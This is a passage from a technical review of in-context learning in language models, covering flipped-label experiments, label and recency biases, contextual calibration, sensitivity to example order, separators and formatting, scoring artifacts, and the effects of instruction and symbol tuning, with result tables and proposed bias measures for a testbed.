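| Gemma-3-4B (instruct) | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 90.7 | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B (instruct) | 87.3 | 87.0 | 80.7 | 60.9 | 91.8 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 | 94.0 | 0.48 |
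| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 | 91.9 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruct) | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 92.5 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-12B (instruct) | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 93.1 | 0.35 |

The study excluded outputs that were not valid labels, so every wrong answer here is a flipped label. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B therefore gave the flipped label for 63% of reviews after eight demonstrations. The results support the claim that eight demonstrations are usually too few for models of this size to flip their labels. They do not support the claim that these models cannot do so, because every model's accuracy was still falling between four and eight demonstrations.

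A low score with flipped labels can look like evidence that the model followed them, so it needs to be compared with the model's score without demonstrations. On hate speech, Gemma-3-1B scored 35.9% with eight flipped demonstrations, but it scored 30.2% with none. It already mislabeled most of these texts, so the flipped labels mostly matched the answers it gave without demonstrations.

On tasks with more than two classes, by contrast, the demonstrations disrupted the ordinary label mapping of the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, but the model did not adopt the new one. On SNLI, an inference dataset with three labels, 54% of its eight-shot answers were correct and 24%, fewer than guessing would give, matched the permuted label. On four-class news topics, 44% were correct, 21% matched the permuted label, and 35% matched neither.

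Other recent results also conflict. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested state space models, which process text through a running internal state, and transformer hybrids. It reports that all of them learned flipped labels in context, including two with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), by contrast, prompting alone did very badly when the experimenters swapped "Yes" and "No" in a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. The model has to trace the route before it can reverse the answer, so the task's difficulty may matter as well as the prior.

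### Definitions, label names and demonstrations in conflict

Practical prompts often include definitions of the labels, which can conflict with both the label names and the demonstrations. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* tested these conflicts on news about protests in the United States, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party platforms.

With no demonstrations in the prompt, reassigning the label definitions had little influence on Mistral-7B's answers. The experimenters attached each definition to a different label name and asked the model to classify 1,000 texts per dataset, using ten rearrangements. On the protest news, 11% of its answers matched the new definitions and 56% matched the original labels. On the party platforms, 3% matched the new definitions and 30% matched the original labels, so most answers matched neither.

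Demonstrations had much more influence. The experimenters swapped two label names, such as "protest" and "rally", in the demonstrations and kept everything else the same. They counted how many answers moved from one label to the other. The table shows the percentages on the test sets, with and without a codebook containing the original definitions.

| Model and prompt | Party platforms | Protest news | Political violence |
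|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, demonstrations only | 45 | 64 | 70 |
| Mistral-7B, with codebook | 26 | 44 | 65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, demonstrations only | 71 | 69 | 89 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, with codebook | 9 | 20 | 79 |

When the prompt contained only demonstrations, the larger model followed the swapped labels more often on all three datasets, as Wei and colleagues would predict. When the codebook was added, the smaller model followed them more often on two of the three. A larger model may respond more strongly to whatever the prompt contains, including text that supports the usual meaning of the labels. If so, the effect of size depends on whether the prompt describes the task.

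When the experimenters gave every definition a new label and changed the demonstrations to match, Mistral-7B largely followed the new mapping. Its weighted F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall, rose from at most 0.03 with the original demonstrations to between 0.49 and 0.70. So a 7-billion-parameter model can use familiar label names in unfamiliar ways. But this test was easier than the one Wei and colleagues used, because the demonstrations resembled the query and the model could often have copied a label from them.

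### Is it the number of parameters?

The best evidence that model size matters comes from PaLM, because its three versions had the same training data and procedure. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the flipped-label test on other model families, with 16 demonstrations and 1,000 test prompts per dataset. Flipped labels again affected the larger models more, in both base and chat versions. The paper also offers a theory of the effect.

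Size alone does not explain whether a model follows flipped labels. With 32 flipped demonstrations, the accuracy of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters fell only to chance. Llama-3.1-8B, a much later model with about a twentieth of the parameters, fell below chance on film reviews with eight. The comparison is rough because the GPT-3 result is an average over several datasets. Within the Gemma family, the 4-billion-parameter model followed the flipped labels less than the 1-billion-parameter model did.

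Training can also change these abilities in a model without changing its number of parameters. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints, copies of a model saved during pretraining, measuring task recognition with random labels and task learning with unrelated symbols as labels. From one checkpoint to the next, one ability often improved while the other got worse. In the Pythia family, whose models differ only in size, these trade-offs were generally milder in larger models. Models trained on more data showed the trade-offs later in training.

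The order of the training data may matter too. In-context learning in MiniCPM, a model with 2 billion parameters, stopped improving late in the first training stage and improved again when the developers added high-quality labeled data. This was not a controlled comparison, and Wang, Tang and colleagues did not test flipped labels. Still, their results make it risky to treat parameter count as the cause. Larger models tend to be newer and to have seen more text, and separating these factors requires experiments that vary size and training independently.

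### Is the change abrupt or gradual?

Wei and colleagues call the ability emergent, which suggests a sudden change at some size. But the PaLM models differ in size by factors of about eight, so a gradual change between two of them would look the same as a sudden one.

A test with a fixed number of demonstrations can also turn a gradual change into a jump. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model a language model's choice between two interpretations of a prompt as a running total of evidence. Applied to flipped labels, their model has the form

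$$\ln\frac{p(\text{flipped task}\mid D_k)}{p(\text{ordinary task}\mid D_k)}=b+\gamma\,k^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the logarithm of the prior odds, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$, between zero and one, makes each further demonstration count for less. As k grows, the probability of the flipped task rises slowly at first, quickly around one half, and then levels off. Most of the evidence for this model comes from prompts that lead Llama-3.1-8B to adopt a persona, although Bigelow and colleagues also included a sentiment task with permuted labels.

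In the earlier two-task example, $\alpha$ is zero and $\gamma$ is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. With the same $\gamma$ but an $\alpha$ of 0.5, a model that gives the flipped task a prior of one in a hundred needs five demonstrations to switch, and a model with a prior of one in ten thousand needs 18. In an eight-shot test, only the first model would follow the flipped labels. Even if priors or $\gamma$ changed smoothly with model size, the ability to follow flipped labels would seem to appear suddenly in such a test.

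Two findings from Kossen and colleagues suggest that this account is incomplete. In the formula, enough evidence eventually overcomes any prior, but in their experiments performance leveled off when labels opposed the prior. None of the extra instructions they tried fully solved the problem. A large $\alpha$ could look like a plateau within the length of a prompt, so this evidence does not rule out the formula.

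The two-task example can also mispredict the effect of flipping only some labels. With 32 demonstrations and a prior of one in ten thousand, its model keeps its usual answers until about 57% of labels are flipped, then switches almost at once. Real models can be affected by a much smaller share of flipped labels. Yoo and colleagues found that GPT-J lost 14 points on film reviews when only a quarter of the labels were wrong.

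### The pattern a testbed should reproduce

On two-class tasks with a strong prior, the evidence supports this pattern:

- With few demonstrations, models mostly keep the ordinary meaning of the labels, so $R_k$ is well below one half.
- $R_k$ rises with the number of flipped demonstrations. With k fixed, accuracy falls as the flipped share grows, and it falls further in models that follow flips well.
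- Among models with the same training data, larger ones generally have a higher $R_k$ and can cross one half where smaller ones do not.
- Some models learn unrelated labels at a number of demonstrations where they still fail to follow flipped ones.

The gap between unrelated and flipped labels is a better target than the size at which models cross 50%, because that size varies with the task, the training and the prompt. Let $U_k$ be accuracy with k demonstrations that have unrelated labels, and let $F_k$ be the share of answers that match the flipped label when all k labels are flipped. A testbed should contain models for which $U_k$ is well above 50% while $F_k$ is below 50%, and $F_k$ should rise as k grows.

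This test needs some label tokens that acquired a meaning in training and some that did not. A model without a semantic prior would fail because it would learn flipped labels as easily as correct ones. A model that relied only on its weights would also fail, because its $F_k$ would stay low no matter how many demonstrations the prompt contained.

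## How do example order, label frequency and formatting sway the answer?

Few-shot prompts can fail even when every label is correct. Zhao and colleagues gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 two correctly labeled film reviews, a negative one followed by a positive one, and it classified 88.5% of new reviews correctly. When they swapped the two examples, accuracy fell to 51.3%, about what guessing would give.

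Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four reviews to use as demonstrations and tried all 24 orders of each set. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. This could not happen in the two-task example above, where the order of the evidence makes no difference.

### Three biases in GPT-3

To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues varied the labels in four-shot prompts and counted how often the model answered "Positive". Half of the test reviews were positive, so an accurate model would give that answer about half the time.

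Majority-label bias was strong in unbalanced prompts. With one demonstration, the model often repeats the label it has seen, which can make one demonstration worse than none. On DBPedia, a task with 14 topics, average accuracy dropped from 36.0% without demonstrations to 25.9% with one. The bias also appeared when the model completed facts such as "Obama was born in". About 50% of its answers repeated an answer from one of the four demonstrations, although a repeat would have been correct only 25% of the time.

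An example's position also affects the answer. After two positive and then two negative reviews, the model strongly favored Negative even though the labels were balanced. This recency bias can outweigh the majority label. When three positive reviews preceded one negative review, nearly 90% of the answers were Negative. (The paper prints this sequence as "P P N" but describes a four-shot prompt with three-quarters positive labels, so it must be P P P N.) In the fact-completion task, the model repeated the first demonstration's answer 8.5 percentage points more often than that answer was correct. For the fourth demonstration's answer, the difference was 16.1 points.

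GPT-3 also showed common-token bias on DBPedia. The dataset has equally many texts on each topic, yet GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Without demonstrations, a label's frequency on the web correlated at 0.67 with how often the model chose it. That correlation is moderate and covers only 14 labels, which also differ in other ways, such as how well they describe their topics.

These biases are hard to separate in ordinary prompts. In a one-shot prompt, for example, the most recent label is also the majority label. Randomly drawn prompts are often unbalanced. If two classes are equally common, one in eight four-shot prompts contains only one label.

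### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues found that the biases mostly shift all of a model's answers in the same direction. They therefore proposed contextual calibration, which estimates the shift and removes it:

1. Keep the demonstrations, but replace the query with a string that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each label and rescale these probabilities so that they add up to one.
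3. For a real query, divide each label's probability by the value from step 2.
4. Choose the label with the largest result.

For the two-shot sentiment prompt printed in the first section, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being Positive and 38.2% of being Negative. Suppose a real review gets 0.58 for Positive and 0.42 for Negative. Dividing each by its "N/A" probability gives 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for Positive and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for Negative, so the answer changes to Negative. In a two-class task, this is equivalent to raising the threshold for Positive from 0.5 to 0.618.

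The table shows four-shot accuracy before and after calibration. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations over five random sets of demonstrations. CB is a textual inference task with three labels.

| Dataset | GPT-3 size | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2.7B | 59.1 (10.2) | 79.9 (7.8) |
| SST-2 | 175B | 93.6 (3.3) | 94.3 (1.0) |
| AG News (news topics) | 2.7B | 43.3 (8.3) | 71.1 (8.5) |
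| AG News | 175B | 61.0 (10.9) | 85.9 (1.3) |
| CB (inference) | 175B | 45.2 (19.4) | 60.7 (6.7) |
| LAMA (fact completion) | 175B | 62.0 (2.4) | 61.8 (2.9) |

Calibration often helped a great deal, which supports the idea of a general shift, but it did not always make the model more stable. On AG News, the smaller model's accuracy rose by 28 points on average but varied as much between sets of demonstrations as before.

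Calibration also depends on which string stands in for the query. With one demonstration on SST-2, accuracy was 66.5% before calibration, 69.1% after calibrating with "the", and 79.4% with "the man". Zhao and colleagues averaged over "N/A", a mask token and an empty string, which gave 79.0%. None of these strings is guaranteed to be neutral for a particular model.

### How large are order effects in newer models?

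Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022) studied order in more detail in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, reordering fixed sets of demonstrations on tasks such as SST-2 and AG News. According to Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, the best orders came close to the state of the art, while the worst did little better than guessing. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, add that an order that worked well for one model often did not for another.

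Li and colleagues asked whether order matters as much as the choice of demonstrations. For each task they drew ten sets of demonstrations and put each set in ten random orders. Classification prompts had twice as many demonstrations as classes, so between 8 and 28. If $a_{ij}$ is the accuracy for set $i$ in order $j$, order sensitivity is

$$\sigma_{\text{order}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\operatorname{std}\left(a_{i1},\dots,a_{iP}\right)$$

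where $M$ is the number of sets and $P$ the number of orders. In other words, they computed the standard deviation across orders for each set and averaged the results. Selection sensitivity is the same calculation with the roles reversed: the standard deviation across sets for each order. Here are the results for seven of their 15 models, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Model | Order sensitivity | Selection sensitivity |
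|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek Distill, 1.5B | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.3 | 2.0 |

On average, selection sensitivity was only about 14% higher than order sensitivity. The gap was about 9% in classification and 46% in tasks where the model had to write out its answer, such as math problems. Li and colleagues conclude that order deserves as much attention as selection. They also describe GPT-5 nano as the most order-sensitive model, but that is true only relative to its selection sensitivity, and several other models were more sensitive to order in absolute terms. Smaller models tended to be less stable, although the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was less stable than the smaller models in its family.

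These effects are much smaller than the 39-point swing in GPT-3. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation of 2 points implies a gap of about 8 points between the best and worst of 24 orders. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different tasks and different numbers of demonstrations. Some of the remaining variation is noise, since each accuracy comes from only 500 test items. If two orders led to different results on 10% of the items, with gains and losses equally likely, noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point.

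Good example orders were easy to find but did not transfer well. Li and colleagues tried 128 random orders and chose the one that did best on separate development examples. In classification, it reached 99% of the best order's test accuracy. But the best order for one set of math problems did no better than an average order on another set.

The classification result may partly be about labels. Li and colleagues sorted each set of demonstrations by label before reordering it, and they averaged each order's score over ten sets. An order that did well therefore tended to have a good arrangement of labels, whatever the individual texts were. That would fit recency bias, although they did not test this explanation. (Their summary of Zhao and colleagues attributes GPT-3's instability to early examples, which is the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues found.)

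### When every demonstration has the same label

The extreme case of label imbalance is a prompt whose demonstrations all have the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested this on six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. In the main task, the model had to decide whether a short description fitted a dog or a cat. Each prompt had eight demonstrations, and Liu scored only queries whose right answer was the label missing from the demonstrations.

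Accuracy on these queries was between 0% and 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B, which did best with balanced labels, fell from 86% to 0%. A model that always answers "cat" would score 0% on dogs but 50% on a balanced test, so these scores, unlike the below-chance scores with flipped labels, do not mean that the model reversed its answers.

Liu then varied the number of "cat" labels from four to eight. In all six models, accuracy on dogs fell as the number rose, with rank correlations between −0.50 and −0.78. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was still 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, but 0% with eight "cat" labels. Liu suggests that the evidence crosses a threshold at that point.

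The position of the "dog" demonstration may also explain the 42%. A single "dog" demonstration just before the query raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same demonstration at the start of the prompt had no effect. The 42% may therefore be an average over prompts where the "dog" label came late and prompts where it came early, in which case the apparent threshold is partly due to recency bias.

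A balanced prompt can also mislead a model if its labels follow a pattern. In Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters, strictly alternating "cat" and "dog" labels lowered accuracy by 72 to 81 points compared with shuffled ones. The sequence ended in "dog", so a model that continued the pattern would answer "cat". Recency bias would instead favor "dog", the last label, so a test with alternating labels would mix the two effects.

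Liu argues that models treat the labels in the prompt as the complete list of possible answers. When the demonstrations had a mix of nonsense labels, such as "foo" and "vex", models gave these words 42% to 67% of the total probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probability of "dog" was probably close to zero from the start. In a version of the task with four animals, models gave the right animal a probability of at most 0.2% even without demonstrations, though they still ranked it first at least 80% of the time.

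A better test left "dog" out of the prompt's labels in the four-animal task. This cut the probability of "dog" on dog queries by a factor of 1.6 to 9.4 compared with balanced prompts, but Llama-3.2-1B still gave it 35% and Qwen3-8B 41%. The labels in the prompt clearly affect a model's answers, but they don't limit these two models to the labels shown.

Contextual calibration helped on two of three tasks when Liu applied it to Pythia-1B with single-label prompts. Accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on arithmetic and from 0% to 60% on dogs and cats, but stayed at 0% on negation. Calibration may have removed the whole effect of the single label on dogs and cats, since Pythia-1B scored only 56% with balanced labels in the main comparison. Liu instead counts the remaining 40 points as uncorrected error. Calibration failed more clearly on negation. If a prompt stops the query from affecting the model's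 output, the label probabilities are the same for every input, and no change of threshold can recover the right answers.

### Spaces, separators and line breaks

Formatting alone can change a model's answers. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the wording, the demonstrations and their order fixed and varied only the format. They wrote a grammar that generates formats with the same meaning. It can, for example, put "Passage" in capitals, replace the colon after it, or change how answer options are numbered.

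One study tested ten random prompt formats on each of 53 tasks and measured the spread between the highest and lowest accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 points. It was at least 15 points on a fifth of the tasks in every LLaMA-2 setting, and it reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. The spread persisted with larger models and more demonstrations. A format that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, changing the format reversed the result by at least 2 points about 14% of the time.

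Su and colleagues changed only the character between demonstrations, trying 30 options that included a line break, a comma and a question mark. They measured the spread in scores, in percentage points, for four open models on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

| Model (instruct versions) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
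|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust than smaller ones. They compared sizes within a model family only once, and the larger Llama had a smaller spread on two benchmarks and a larger spread on the third.

A single unusual character can account for most of the spread in scores across formats. Gemma-2-9B scored 69.7% on ARC-Challenge with line breaks and between 59.2% and 61.8% with the other characters, so leaving out the line break reduces the spread from 10.5 to 2.6 points. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out the question mark reduces it from 16.4 to 2.4 points. The spread also tends to grow with the number of formats tested, so results based on 10 and 30 formats are not directly comparable.

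Line breaks usually worked well, perhaps because they are common in instruction-tuning data. But the exclamation mark also did well, and the frequency counts that Su and colleagues report do not explain why.

Naming the separator at the start of the prompt raised average accuracy in every reported comparison, in one case from 52.2% to 77.8%, but it did not reliably reduce the spread in accuracy between separators. In the individual scores for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, the spread rose from 29 to 46 points because accuracy improved much more with some separators than with others.

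### How much of this comes from the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose a prompt asks for an answer of the form "I have chosen option B". The next word is then "I", so comparing the probabilities of the four option letters at that point is a poor measure of the model's choice. A rule that searches the output for an exact phrase can also miss a correct answer that is worded differently.

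One study tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark, scoring them both by standard methods and by having another language model check each response against the right answer. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 28 points when scoring compared option probabilities, but only 0.5 points when the other model judged the responses. On math problems, where the standard method could recognize equivalent answers, accuracy varied little across templates with either method.

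This is strong evidence about the wording of instructions but much weaker evidence about few-shot prompts. The multiple-choice templates contained no demonstrations, so they had no demonstration order or label balance to vary. Demonstrations also show the model where the label goes, which makes it more reasonable to compare label probabilities at that position.

The scoring method still matters in few-shot tests. Sclar and colleagues mainly checked whether the right option was the most probable of the valid ones, and they found even larger spreads when they required the output to start with the exact answer. Su and colleagues' most striking result, a 45.6-point spread for GPT-4o on MMLU, comes from generated text, and they had to write their own rule to extract the answers because the standard one failed. GPT-4o averaged 69% across separators but scored 33% with the question mark, and some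 of that drop could be due to correct answers that the extraction rule missed.

A model's average accuracy can stay almost constant across prompt templates even when its answers change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. When human annotators checked a sample of responses for Hua and colleagues, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others on 27% of the questions. A test of sensitivity should therefore count changed answers as well as changes in accuracy.

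### Measuring each bias

For a two-class task with labels A and B, the three biases can be measured from the average share of probability that goes to label A. Let $D$ be the demonstrations, and let the $n$ queries $x_i$ include equally many of each class:

$$t(D)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(A\mid D,x_i)}{p(A\mid D,x_i)+p(B\mid D,x_i)}$$

A value near one half means that the model does not favor either label overall.

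**Majority-label bias** is the change in this share when A goes from the rare label to the common one:

$$B_{\text{maj}}=\mathbb{E}\left[t(D)\mid\text{three quarters A}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[t(D)\mid\text{one quarter A}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random sets and orders of correctly labeled demonstrations. If some training tasks have unequal label frequencies, a good predictor should learn from the labels in the prompt that one label is more common, so a positive value is not necessarily a mistake. Researchers should therefore compare a testbed's value with that of the best possible predictor for its training data.

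**Recency bias** requires equally many A and B labels in every prompt, in random order. For each position $j$, let $y_j$ be the label at that position and compute

$$B_j=\mathbb{E}\left[t(D)\mid y_j=A\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[t(D)\mid y_j=B\right]$$

Under recency bias, $B_j$ is positive for the last position and lower for earlier ones. Suppose a two-shot prompt gives A a share of 0.7 when A comes last and 0.4 when B comes last. Then $B_2$ is 0.3 and $B_1$ is −0.3. Every prompt has the same label counts, so the values always add up to zero and majority-label bias cannot inflate them.

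**Common-token bias** needs several label words with known frequencies in the training data. Let $f_c$ be the frequency of word $c$ and $t_c$ its average share of the label probability without demonstrations. The measure is the slope $\lambda$ of a straight line:

$$\ln t_c=a+\lambda\ln f_c$$

A slope of zero means no bias, and a slope of one means that a word twice as frequent gets twice the share. In a testbed, the experimenter can repeat the test with many random assignments of words to classes, which removes the problem that "book" and "artist" differ in more than frequency.

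Three further measures cover the other effects:

- **Order sensitivity** is $\sigma_{\text{order}}$, together with the share of queries whose answer changes between two random orders of the same demonstrations.
- **Format sensitivity** is the standard deviation and the spread of accuracy over a fixed number of equivalent formats. A testbed needs interchangeable separators in its training data for this test.
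- **Single-label fixation** is accuracy on class B queries as the number of A labels rises from half to all of the demonstrations. Prompts that end in A and prompts that end in B need separate curves, since one late label can reverse the result.

These measures should come with the total probability the model gives to the valid labels. If that total is close to zero, small differences between very unlikely words determine the answer, and the scoring problem that Hua and colleagues describe may explain the result.

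## Do these behaviors hold across model families and after instruction tuning?

Many of the best-known measurements come from GPT-3 and other models that had only been pretrained. Developers now usually train a model further before releasing it, which can change how it responds to demonstrations.

Instruction tuning further trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, each with the desired answer. A model without this training is a base model. Flan-PaLM was tuned on about 1,800 tasks, some of them with demonstrations in the prompt.

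Instruction tuning could affect a signature in two ways. Its tasks use ordinary label words, so the model repeatedly sees "positive" used to mean positive, which should strengthen the semantic prior. The instructions can also make the demonstrations redundant. If a prompt asks whether a review is positive or negative, a model can answer without using the labeled examples, so training does little to teach it to learn from them.

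### What instruction tuning did to PaLM

The clearest comparison comes from the flipped-label experiments described earlier, in which Wei, Zhou and their co-authors gave PaLM and Flan-PaLM the same tests. The instruction-tuned models did better when the labels were "Foo" and "Bar". The difference was largest at 8 billion parameters, where Flan-PaLM beat PaLM by 9.6 points and almost matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. With flipped labels, only base PaLM's accuracy fell below chance, so the tuned models were worse at following the demonstrations. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning improves the learning of new mappings but strengthens the semantic prior even more.

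The evidence formula from the flipped-label section can describe both changes. Suppose, with invented numbers and $\alpha$ at zero, that tuning moves the log prior odds $b$ of the flipped task from −4.5 to −12.5 and raises the evidence strength $\gamma$ from 1 to 1.5. The model then needs nine flipped demonstrations to switch, up from five. With unrelated labels, the model has no prior to overcome, so a larger $\gamma$ makes it learn faster.

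It is less clear that all instruction tuning has this effect. The InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned, yet it largely followed flipped labels. Wei and Zhou's team did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they could not tell whether the two families shared the same base models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* tested both the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B. On film reviews, the instruct version followed flipped labels about 10 points less often than the base version, a change in the same direction as in PaLM, but both versions still followed them more often than not.

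### Tuning on arbitrary labels

If ordinary label words make the demonstrations redundant, replacing those words should make the demonstrations necessary. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested this on Flan-PaLM in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They fine-tuned the model on few-shot prompts from 22 datasets, leaving out the instructions and replacing the labels with random numbers, words or strings of letters, so the model could work out each task only from the input-label pairs in the prompt.

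They then tested the models on datasets that neither tuning stage had used, with four demonstrations per class. The table gives average accuracy before and after symbol tuning, except for flipped labels, where it gives only the change. Guessing would score 42.4% in the first two results columns.

| Flan-PaLM size | Ordinary labels, with instruction | Unrelated labels, no instruction | Change with flipped labels |
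|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 44.2 → 52.8 | +26.5 |
| 62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 50.5 → 60.3 | +33.7 |
| 540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 58.1 → 63.6 | +34.0 |

This flipped-label test flipped the labels of both the demonstrations and the test queries, so a model that follows the flip scores above 50%, whereas in the earlier experiments it would score below 50%. Symbol tuning raised scores substantially, but from far below 50%, and the symbol-tuned models were not significantly above chance on average. They did about as well as the original base models or slightly better, so symbol tuning restored an ability that instruction tuning had suppressed but did not make the models reliable at following flips. They did clearly follow flips on some datasets, including SUBJ, which had also been the easiest to flip in the earlier experiments.

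The smallest model lost 6.3 points with ordinary labels, and Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted and lost some of its prior knowledge. When they mixed symbol-tuning data with ordinary instruction data, a 16% share of symbol-tuning data was enough to change performance with unrelated labels, while the ability to follow flipped labels kept improving as the share rose. Most of the change came within 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, compared with 40,000 steps of instruction tuning for the two smaller PaLM models, so a short final stage of training can alter a signature considerably.

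Training a model on few-shot prompts is not enough to produce this result. Min and colleagues tested MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large further trained on many tasks presented as demonstrations followed by a query. The pairing of inputs and labels mattered even less to MetaICL than to their other models, and the format mattered more. They suggested that this kind of training encourages a model to use the simplest features of demonstrations. MetaICL trained on meaningful labels, so it could answer without learning the mapping, which symbol tuning prevents. MetaICL and the symbol-tuned model differ in size and many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

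### State-space and hybrid models

A signature that appeared only in transformers might come from their architecture and not from their training data. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* compared seven base models with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters:

- three transformers (Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5)
- two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba2)
- two hybrids, Hymba, which runs attention and Mamba side by side in each layer, and Zamba2, which inserts an attention layer after every six Mamba2 layers

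The experimenters used 17 fact-retrieval tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and 16 tasks that depend on understanding a text, such as sentiment analysis. Prompts had 4 to 32 demonstrations, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers correct.

On the text tasks, all seven models were sensitive to the share of correct answers in the demonstrations. When at most a quarter of the answers were correct, adding demonstrations lowered accuracy. This is further evidence against the broad claim that labels hardly matter, and it comes from models not much larger than the smallest ones Min and colleagues tested.

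Demonstrations with correct labels improved the performance of the transformers, Mamba and Hymba compared with no demonstrations, but helped Mamba2 and Zamba2 only marginally. Those two models could still lose a lot of accuracy when all the labels were wrong, so the demonstrations did influence their predictions.

In the study's flipped-label test, even Mamba2 and Zamba2 did better with demonstrations than without them when answers were scored against the flipped labels. The transformers gained the most from additional demonstrations.

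The study's conclusion that all seven models learned the flipped labels may be too strong, because the study measures improvement over a prompt with no demonstrations. Suppose a model labels 70% of reviews correctly without demonstrations. It would then score 30% against flipped labels. If flipped demonstrations only confuse the model into guessing at random, its score rises to 50%, a gain of 20 points, even though it has not learned the flipped labels. This objection assumes that the study also scored the baseline against flipped labels, as its description implies. A score above 50% on two-class tasks would be better evidence of learning.

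Models that behaved similarly also responded differently to changes in their internal activity. The experimenters recorded the average output of individual components on ten-shot prompts, then added those averages while the model processed prompts without demonstrations. In the two hybrids, adding outputs from attention components improved fact retrieval much more than adding those from Mamba components. In Mamba2, the procedure had little effect.

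### Sensitivity inside the model

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how 50 open models respond to small changes in a prompt's template, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". Unlike the format studies described earlier, this study looked mainly at what underlies the model's final answer.

Their method masks some of the words in a multiple-choice question and its options, and records the log odds of the right answer for every combination of masked words. This gives the effect of each group of words beyond what its smaller parts contribute. For two words $a$ and $b$, with $v$ for the log odds when only the listed words are visible, the effect is

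$$I_{ab}=v(a,b)-v(a)-v(b)+v(\varnothing)$$

The sensitivity score compares each effect under two templates. If the effect is $I$ under one and $I'$ under the other, the change is

$$\frac{|I-I'|}{\tfrac12\left(|I|+|I'|\right)}$$

The score averages this change over all groups of words that had a sizable effect under at least one template. It ranges from 0 to 2, and an effect that changes sign always counts as 2. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the combined effect of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, while that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06.

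The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Even the lowest score is as large as if every effect had shrunk to less than a quarter of its size. Four factors went with lower scores:

- **Tuning:** almost all instruct or chat models scored lower than their base versions.
- **Size:** larger models within a family scored lower.
- **Architecture:** dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, scored lower than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. The difference remained when the number of parameters in use was similar.
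- **Demonstrations:** few-shot prompts scored lower than prompts without examples, and for most models the first example made the biggest difference.

Qin and colleagues measured effects inside the model rather than accuracy, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with those of Sclar and colleagues, who found that accuracy still varied widely between formats in larger models and with more demonstrations. In Qin and colleagues' study, most of the sizable effects were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same, and their score gives weak and strong effects the same weight. Models with lower scores tended to give more consistent answers, but a falling score does not show that the accuracy spread has fallen by a similar amount. Changed answers are therefore the more direct measure for comparison with a testbed. The internal score would help show whether similar answers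 come from similar processing.

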